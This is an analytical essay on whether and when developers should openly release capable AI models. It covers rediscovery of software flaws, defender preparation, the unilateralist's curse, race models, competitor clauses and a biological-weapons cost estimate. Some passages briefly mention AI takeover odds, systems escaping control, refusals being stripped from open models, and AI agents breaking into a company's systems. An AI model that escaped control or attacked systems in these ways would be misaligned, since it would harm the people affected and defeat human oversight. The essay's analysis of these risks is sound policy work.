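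The lag also varies between advances. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen.

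For an open model that is no better than its open rivals, the wait can be much shorter. When Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, Moonshot, another Chinese company, was about to announce that it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. If Kimi K3 is as useful to attackers as GLM-5.2, the release of GLM-5.2 brought their attacks forward by only about six weeks. Misusers who can't get specialised chips must wait longer, until a similarly capable model runs on an ordinary graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models of that size catch up with the best ones within a year.

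### How often someone else finds the same software flaw

Software flaws provide an older test of how soon a second party makes the same discovery. Intelligence agencies regularly have to choose between reporting a flaw they find to the software's maker and keeping it secret so they can use it to break into computers. Secrecy is riskier for the public if a criminal is likely to find the same flaw soon. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how likely that is.

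In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records from a private group that looks for secret flaws and writes programs, called exploits, to take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. At least one duplicate report from a different party existed for 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and only 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records are incomplete. For example, two teams independently found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014,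 but the project credits only one.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Secret ones, chosen for use in attacks | Ones reported to the software's maker |
| Who counts as the second finder | An outsider who discloses the flaw | Any second party that reports it |
| Found again within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
| Found again within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% (Chrome), 21.9% (Android) |

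The difference arises mainly because the studies looked at different flaws. A group that wants to keep using its exploits looks for flaws that others will miss, often by methods that others don't use. The reports in the second study include many flaws that were easy to find and some that automated testing found. For instance, Herr and colleagues counted a duplicate if an outsider and Google's own testing system found the same flaw.

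Each study also missed some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart counted only discoveries that became public, so a flaw that a criminal or a foreign agency had also found and kept secret still counted as unknown. Herr and colleagues counted a second discovery only if somebody reported it, and people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. Both limits make the recorded rate of rediscovery lower than the true one, although one person reporting the same flaw under several names could inflate Herr and colleagues' figures.

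The timing of rediscoveries further complicates the comparison, because it suggests that some may not have been independent. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly a result of the method, since later finds go unreported, but it also fits the idea that finders influence one another. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers whose public work suggested that Microsoft's malware scanner had more flaws to find. People who found flaws in the scanner because of that work weren't making independent discoveries.

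Ablon and Bogart's own report contains a second, higher estimate. They followed 127 of the exploits from the day the group found the flaw and estimated that the flaw took an average of 6.9 years to become public. Like the first-arrival formula, this estimate assumes a constant rate, which fits the data fairly well. It implies that three-quarters of the flaws become public within 9.6 years, and the observed figure was 9.5. The fit is worse early on, since a constant rate implies two years for the first quarter to become public, and the observed figure was one and a half.

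An average life of 6.9 years means a 13.5% chance of disclosure each year, more than twice the 5.76% figure. The lower figure is a median over one-year periods, so it gives little weight to the worst years, and it describes a stock of both old and new flaws. The 13.5% figure is a better guide to how long a newly found flaw will stay secret. It is also within the range of the second study's yearly figures, although the disagreement about the first three months remains.

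Even the highest of these rates is low compared with AI, where open models have repeatedly matched closed ones within months. But an attacker can use a different flaw, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be so common that another one usually exists. A low rediscovery rate therefore doesn't show that publishing a flaw adds years of harm. The analyst also has to estimate how long attackers would need to find any flaw that serves the same purpose.

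Both studies also predate current AI tools. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers use the same techniques. If attackers and defenders now run the same few models on the same software, they will probably find the same flaws more often than people did in 2017.

### What defenders can do with the time

The calculations so far assume a constant harm rate until the next release, but in practice hospitals repair their systems. Suppose these repairs halve the harm rate every six months, whether or not anyone has published a hacking program. If A publishes now, break-ins start at 3.3 a month, fall to 1.7 a month after six months, and continue to fall. The total over all future years is r × 6/ln 2, or roughly 29 break-ins. If A waits six months, break-ins start at 1.7 a month and total about 14.

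The six-month delay prevents half the harm because it skips the first six months, when half of all the break-ins would occur. A year's delay would prevent three-quarters. Without preparation, the break-ins would start six months later and continue at the same rate, so the delay would prevent only 10% of the total over five years.

A can prevent this harm only while nobody else publishes. If B releases an equally good program after two months, A's restraint prevents 21% of the harm, and waiting another four months prevents no more. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months and a harm rate that halves every six months, a company that kept its model closed would prevent between 37% and 55% of the total harm. AISI similarly describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can run equally capable models without the same safeguards.

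The six-month halving time is invented, and critics of delay can object that defenders may prepare only once a threat is public. A hospital with a small budget has little reason to replace a working machine because of a program it has never seen. If preparation starts only on the day of release, the total is 29 break-ins whether A publishes now or in six months, so the delay only postpones them. If the hospitals connect 10% more vulnerable machines during the delay and repair nothing, the total rises by 10%.

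The truth probably lies between these two cases. If preparation halves the harm rate every 12 months before a release and every six months after it, a six-month delay prevents 29% of the harm. To estimate how much a delay is worth, an analyst therefore needs to know how fast defenders work before the release, not just how fast they react afterwards.

Developers can alarm defenders without publishing a dangerous tool. They can demonstrate it, tell software makers what it found, or give defenders access first. AISI says that the hacking results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings, although neither model's weights were public. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. These cases show that people will issue warnings before an open release, but they don't show how many organisations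 act on them.

An open release can also help defenders by giving them a tool they can run themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The example only partly supports Delangue's argument, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

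A security fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had worked out flaws in the browser Firefox from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Herr and colleagues write that users and organisations often put off installing a fix for months. Preparation time therefore has to include installation. If the lag is four months and a hospital takes three months to install updates, it will be protected in time only against flaws that the software's maker fixes in the first month.

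## Allowing for the decisions of other developers

The timing estimates assumed that the other developers' plans were fixed. But developers can judge the same release differently, and one developer's decision can change what the others do. The number of developers affects both the differences in judgment and the influence of each decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that several developers have each written a hospital break-in program, that publishing one would do more harm than good, and that all of them want to do the right thing. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten, it is 65%. The chance rises even though the developers in the larger group are no more careless, because one mistake is enough to release the program.

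*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developer who releases first is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, saying they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

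In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of the error, one person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of four people does so about half the time. If the net harm is three times as large, at least one of five people goes ahead less than 1% of the time. The curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful releases, about which reasonable people disagree.

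The 41% and 65% figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed safety test, the chance of a mistaken release is closer to 10%. Self-interest raises the chance. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a company that would profit from a release is more likely to judge it safe. If each developer's chance of a mistake is 20% instead of 10%, the chance of at least one mistaken release among five developers rises from 41% to 67%.

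### Remedies, and the good releases they might block

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The developers could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but it can be impractical when the evidence is itself dangerous. People who have seen the same facts also often still disagree.

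A developer could also raise its own threshold for release by assuming that its estimate is the most optimistic in the group and asking what the release is worth if everybody else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and to 1 with four. Developers don't need to communicate to do this, but each needs a rough idea of how many others there are, and few people reason this carefully.

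The third way is for each developer to keep their own opinion but let the group decide. The group might follow an existing law, hold a majority vote, or let each member imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the chance of a mistake would fall to one person's 10%. A majority vote would lower it further. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least three are wrong only 0.9% of the time. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

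It isn't obvious who should vote. If only those able to release a technology can vote, developers who thought it too dangerous to build are excluded, so the remaining voters are likely to be too optimistic. The vote also excludes the people who would be harmed. Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

A more serious objection is that deferring to the group can block good releases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has mostly turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. But they reply that people may remember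 the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. They also suggest that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg.

The number of beneficial releases a group blocks depends on its decision rule. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial release harmful. A majority vote blocks the release 0.9% of the time. If any one developer can veto it, the group blocks it 41% of the time, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. A majority vote therefore blocks few beneficial releases when mistakes are independent, but it gives no protection when most voters share a mistake, as Ellsberg's colleagues may have.

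### "Someone else will do it anyway"

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

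Developers who say that someone else will release a technology anyway are reasoning much as Rotblat did. Their claim becomes more plausible as the number of developers grows. Having many developers therefore seems to be a reason both for caution, because of the unilateralist's curse, and for going ahead. The two arguments are compatible once we distinguish the first release from later ones.

Suppose the first release would cause 100 units of misuse, later ones would add none, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of releasing. The third column of the table gives the expected harm that one developer adds by choosing to release before it knows what the others will do. This harm is 100 times the chance that none of the others releases.

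| Number of developers | Chance of at least one release | Harm added by a release when the others' choices are unknown | Harm added after someone else's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | n/a |
| 2 | 19% | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 66 | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 39 | 0 |

As the field grows, a release becomes more likely and any one developer's release matters less. But "someone else will do it anyway" is a complete excuse only in the last column. In a field of five, the chance that one of the other four releases is 34%, so the argument removes about a third of the harm. (If the others would release only later, the first release also brings the harm forward.)

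The argument is weakest for a developer about to release first. If rivals have been able to release for months and haven't, they are probably less likely to do so than the developer assumed. Their restraint is also some evidence that they think release would be harmful. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the first developer to release is the most likely to have misjudged the decision, and its mistake would do the most damage.

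The argument that someone else would release anyway can also become true because many developers believe it. Suppose every developer will accept up to 50 units of added harm for the sake of a release's benefits. With five developers, each expects to add 66 units and holds back, but with ten, each expects to add only 39 and releases. All ten are then right that someone else would have released, but they were wrong to give each rival a 10% chance of releasing, because they didn't consider that their rivals would reason the same way.

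### A model of the race to be first

Competition can make developers less careful even before anyone releases anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

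A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so it loses ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

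The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en. If μ is 2 and e is 1, teams take full precautions when there are two of them, but choose a safety level of 0.4 when there are five and 0.2 when there are ten. Each team in a large field is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

What the teams know also matters. The table uses the same μ and e.

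| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. If they also know each other's, the leader cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it, so the danger is greatest when the top two are close in capability.

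Adding teams always increases the danger when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and either increases it or leaves it at zero when no team knows any, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With a μ of 5 and an e of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With a μ of 1 instead, precautions take away so much of a team's lead that going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

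These results depend on several assumptions. The teams compete for a single prize, and every precaution makes a team less likely to win it. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams affect the danger only by changing how much care the winner takes. If the losers' systems could also escape control, each extra team would add a risk of its own. The teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another, so they can't cooperate by rewarding restraint. They can also avoid disaster completely by being careful enough, which nobody has shown to be true of AI.

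### What later models changed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the trade-off but gives companies limited resources to divide between speed and safety. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts the total towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though each would expect to lose from reaching AGI. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can lead companies either to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar, or to wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experience.

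In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every company's work adds to the danger. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. With two companies, each spends 11%, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each spends 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each spends 95%, and the chance is 81%. A rule that set the same spending for all three companies in their joint interest would cut their risk to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario as an assumption and chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would each spend exactly half, so the direction of the results is more useful than the numbers.

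In those calculations, the number of companies does not change the total danger at a given speed, so all the extra risk comes from each company going faster. Gan also tried giving every company a fixed danger of its own. Companies could then slow down as more joined, but the total risk still rose with each added company, from one to five.

One of Gan's results favours publication. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, so part of the race would remain. The catastrophe in the model is also mainly loss of control, so the result doesn't account for the misuse that publication makes possible.

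The models differ on whether a bigger catastrophe makes companies more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares going first with letting a rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond what is safe. At low levels of danger both companies race, at intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

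If a company's rival will take the same risk anyway, holding back would not make the company safer, so the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to its choice. The size matters a great deal if the rival would also slow down, or if the company is the leader and so sets the level of danger itself.

People may not weigh the danger as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk, and those behind chose unsafe development more often. This resembles the behaviour of the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though a game is a poor guide to what a company's board would do.

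### How competitor clauses can start a slide in safeguards

Williams and colleagues warn that, because of competitor clauses, one careless company could lead several others to lower their safeguards at once.

In its clause of April 2025, OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Suppose that, of the three companies whose safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts at misuse, the first two have clauses with this promise. The promise sets no minimum margin, so both could go down to 61%. If the third company then dropped to 30%, they could follow it to 31%. The promise stops them from becoming the worst in the industry or undercutting each other, but not from following a careless company down. OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, is a better defence if the company applies it strictly.

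Errors of judgment could lead companies to keep weakening their safeguards even if none of them is careless. Suppose two companies both stop 99% of attempts, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by five percentage points and aims to stay one point above its estimate. The first believes the second is at 94% and moves to 95%. The second then believes the first is at 90% and moves to 91%. After ten such moves, one of them is at 59%, and both think they have kept their promise. OpenAI's requirement to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards should rule out cuts over such small differences, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check this reliably.

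A slide is also harder to reverse than to start. While the first two companies' safeguards remain at 99% and 95%, the third can restore protection against misuse to 95% by raising its own safeguards to that level. Once the other two have dropped to 61%, the same improvement leaves protection at 61%. So a cut that adds no misuse when a company makes it can add misuse later, by preventing the third company's improvement from raising protection.

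### When no single release makes a difference

Suppose A and B both release, and either release alone would have caused a harm of 100. If either developer had held back, the other's release would still have caused a harm of 100. Each release therefore has a marginal harm of zero given the other, although the two together cause 100. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one person's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each instead takes a single bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but everybody still goes hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is then responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. This answers a developer who excuses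 a release by saying its contribution to the harm is too small to notice. It answers B less directly, since B's release was enough to cause the whole harm but changed nothing because of A's release.

Derek Parfit (1984) discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If we consider only the effect of each act by itself, neither shooter has harmed anyone, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He identified the set by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here, that group is A and B together, so on his view neither is excused because its own act made no difference.

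The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the harm among the developers. Each developer's share is the average harm it would add across every order in which they could have released. Whichever of A and B goes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 50. If there were ten such developers, each would get 10. The method also works for partial overlap. In the hospital example, the first program adds 40 break-ins a year and the second adds 2, so A and B get 21 each, whoever published first.

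Courts have faced a similar problem. Under the usual legal test for causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The operator of each of the five asbestos mines in Williams and colleagues' example could therefore escape liability by pointing to the others. For this reason, some legal systems drop the test when several parties contributed to a harm.

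In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held employers liable for an asbestos cancer if they had materially increased the risk of it. Several employers had exposed the workers to asbestos, and no one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, much as a Shapley value would. Parliament reversed this for the same cancer later that year, letting victims recover the full amount from any one liable employer. These cases are only partly like that of A and B, because the difficulty in them was a lack of proof, whereas everyone may know exactly what A's and B's releases could each do.

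### What a developer can achieve by holding back

A developer's share of blame doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent by holding back. If A is certain to release, B would prevent none, whatever its Shapley share. Suppose each release also brings a benefit of 20. If B held back because its share of 50 exceeds that benefit, the world would suffer the same harm and lose the 20. The table shows the world's total benefits minus harm.

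| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −80 |
| A releases | −80 | −60 |

If B cares only about the total, it should do whatever A does, because the result is worst when only one of them holds back. Both could therefore release even though they want the best for the world and would prefer that neither did.

B usually won't know what A will do. If B holds back, it certainly gives up the benefit of 20, but it prevents the harm of 100 only if A holds back too. B should hold back if the chance that A does so is above 20%. With more developers, B prevents the harm only if all the others hold back. If each of nine others does so with an independent chance of 90%, the chance that they all do is 39%, and B should still hold back. With nineteen others, the chance falls to 14%, which is below the 20% threshold, and B's restraint would probably be wasted.

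A conditional commitment can change those chances. If A promises to hold back as long as B does, and B believes it, B's restraint now prevents the full harm of 100. A's threat to release if B does is also credible, because A's release would then bring a benefit of 20 and add no further harm. A competitor clause also makes a company's restraint depend on others, but it merely permits the company to relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. A conditional commitment helps if both sides announce it in advance, can check each other's compliance, and can hold back at the same time.

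A conditional commitment also has to be in both developers' interests. Suppose each developer cares only about itself and would earn 20 from a release. If each bears 30 of the harm when both release, each loses 10, so both would prefer joint restraint and the commitment can hold. If each bears only 10 of the harm, each gains 10 and has no reason to sign. Outsiders then bear the other 80, and they would need a law or some other penalty to protect them.

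Fudenberg and Koh show how a similar threat can work over time. Companies hold back now because they expect a rival to start racing if they don't. Secrecy weakens the threat, since a company that can hide its progress builds a larger lead before the rival reacts. Open releases pose a further problem. A rival can respond to a release, but neither company can undo it, so the threat has to deter the first one.

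Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary pledges. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their spending on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The companies would also break a pledge to follow the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. However, each company in the model chooses one level of spending for the whole race, so its rivals can't punish a breach. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to a breach, but their model has only two companies. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence about how well these work in the long run is still limited.

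Such an agreement is harder to reach when there are more developers. One solution is a promise that takes effect only when every developer able to release has signed, so that no developer gives up the benefit of releasing while another releases anyway. But any developer can then block the agreement by refusing to sign. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is only about 35%.

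## Choosing between open release, delay and restricted access

A developer that can't rely on an agreement with its rivals still has to decide what to do with its own model. It has more choices than publishing the weights or withholding them, and each choice reduces a different part of the estimated harm.

### Six options

In the table, H is again the model's stand-alone harm and r its monthly harm.

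| Option | What it changes in the estimate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Nothing, so the full estimate applies | The chance to reverse the decision |
| Open release after a delay | Removes the first months of harm, and lowers r if defenders use the time | The same months of benefits |
| Open release without dangerous training data | Lowers H for the subjects left out | Worse help with legitimate work in those subjects |
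| Defenders first | Lowers r before anyone else gets access | Benefits to everyone outside the chosen group, for a time |
| Closed service | Lowers H, because some misusers get caught and others stay away | Users' privacy and independence |
| No release | Removes misuse, except by thieves | All the benefits to outsiders |

Delay alone can reduce the net harm of a release but can't make the release worthwhile. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 10 and harm of 15 each month until a rival publishes an equivalent model in six months. Publishing now would do 30 more harm than good, publishing in three months would do 15 more, and never publishing would avoid the loss altogether. If the benefits were larger than the harm, each month of delay would lose some of that net benefit. A delay therefore makes sense only if something useful happens during it, such as hospitals repairing their systems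 or the developer finding out what its model can do. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but may become safe to publish once society is better prepared and safeguards have improved.

A developer can also leave dangerous material, such as virology papers, out of the training data. Someone with the right data and enough skill can fine-tune the knowledge back in, so this mainly stops amateurs. Small models lose the least usefulness, because their users mostly want help with mathematics or programming. Filtering data works less well against hacking, because a model uses much the same skills to find flaws in software as to write it. Özcan and colleagues describe a related method, machine unlearning, which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Researchers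 don't yet know whether it works on a large scale or survives retraining.

In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to a model that could help attackers. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. Early access is most useful when the model itself helps with defence, as it does against hacking. OpenAI thought the best measures against biological weapons might have nothing to do with AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Early access would then mainly serve to warn defenders. A small hospital is also less likely to get early access than a large software company, though it may need the help more.

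A developer that runs its model as a closed service can still act against misuse after release. By March 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI says it couldn't have done this if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. With a closed service, though, users have to accept the developer's prices and rules, and researchers usually can't study the model's internal workings.

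Some developers have kept a model completely private. Seger and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Keeping a model private still leaves the risks of theft, accidents and loss of control, and users who wanted the model may turn to a less careful developer's product.

### Discounting the benefits as well

Existing products reduce the benefits of a release as well as the harm. Suppose a new open model would cause 100 units of harm and bring 120 units of benefit if nothing like it existed. The table shows how much harm and benefit its release would add in four situations.

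| What people can already use | Harm added | Benefit added | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| An open model that meets 95% of everyone's needs | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| An open model that meets 95% of misusers' needs and 80% of other users' | 5 | 24 | +19 |
| A monitored service that meets 30% of misusers' needs and 80% of other users' | 70 | 24 | −46 |

If existing products already provide the same share of a new release's harms as of its benefits, the release's net effect is smaller but stays positive or negative as before. A similar model already being available therefore can't by itself make a bad release good. It can change the decision only if the existing model suits misusers better or worse than it suits other people. An open release looks worst when the existing product is a monitored service, because most legitimate users are content with the service but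 many attackers are not.

Openly releasing a model can still have three benefits when a similar model exists. The first is a lower price. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), first published by Lawfare, describes a congressional report on why American companies use Chinese open models. The report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but it didn't estimate the cost of running an open model privately. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. But the thirtyfold saving comes from the first cheap model of a given quality. If another developer then publishes an equally good model that costs 10% less to run, its users save only that 10%. Criminals also pay the lower price, so this benefit comes with some extra misuse.

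The second benefit is competition, which puts pressure on every seller, including those whose customers never switch. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free models pose little threat to the leading companies if customers still think the best models are worth paying for. If customers leave, they have judged the premium too high. This benefit shrinks as more sellers enter, since a second seller usually lowers prices more than a twentieth does.

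The third is independence from a single supplier. On 12 June 2026, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. A company running its own copy of an open model would have kept it. Some users therefore want open releases because they can't be withdrawn, which is also what makes them risky.

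A second open model does less than the first to make users independent of closed systems, unless some users can't rely on the first. Just Security argues that many governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to depend on expensive closed systems. If American developers stopped publishing open models, these users would build on Chinese ones. An American open model might therefore benefit users who can't rely on a Chinese one, even if an equally capable Chinese model is already out. It might also add hardly any misuse, because few criminals care where a model comes from.

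### A decision about biological weapons

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open models that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a higher chance or deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence want to carry out such an attack.

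Greenblatt compared a world that has such open models with one that has none and whose closed models have good safeguards. His figure therefore covers all such open models together. A single release adds only the deaths that occur before somebody else publishes an equivalent. The deaths in the table are calculated from his uncertain figure and are not his own estimates.

| When someone else would publish an equivalent | Harm added | Expected deaths added |
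|---|---|---|
| It is already out | None | 0 |
| Certainly, in six months | 6 months | 50,000 |
| Probably (90%), in six months on average | 11.4 months | 95,000 |

The 11.4 months come from the earlier calculation with a five-year horizon. The table assumes the deaths are spread evenly over time and the later model is a full substitute. If Greenblatt's figure is ten times too high, the release still adds 5,000 to 9,500 deaths, far more than most companies would knowingly risk.

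Greenblatt values the harm at $1 million to $10 million per death, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 50,000 deaths would cost $50 billion to $500 billion. Because the developer could offer the same model as a closed service, only the benefits that such a service couldn't provide should be weighed against this harm. Greenblatt calculates that openness would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% to offset a full year of harm, and he doubts that it would. If ordinary benefits were all that mattered, a developer in this position should choose the closed service.

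However, Greenblatt thinks a different benefit probably outweighs the deaths. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, remove its refusals and study its internal workings, which helps them find ways to prevent a loss of control. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects about 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, to die on average from takeover and other AI-related causes. A release that adds 50,000 deaths would therefore prevent more deaths than it causes if it reduced the expected 1.6 billion by more than one part in 32,000.

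The required reduction is too small for anyone to tell whether a release had achieved it. An increase of the same size is just as hard to rule out, since open models may also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. The conclusion also depends on his high estimate of the later danger. He says the deaths probably wouldn't be worth it if he expected people to handle future risks well.

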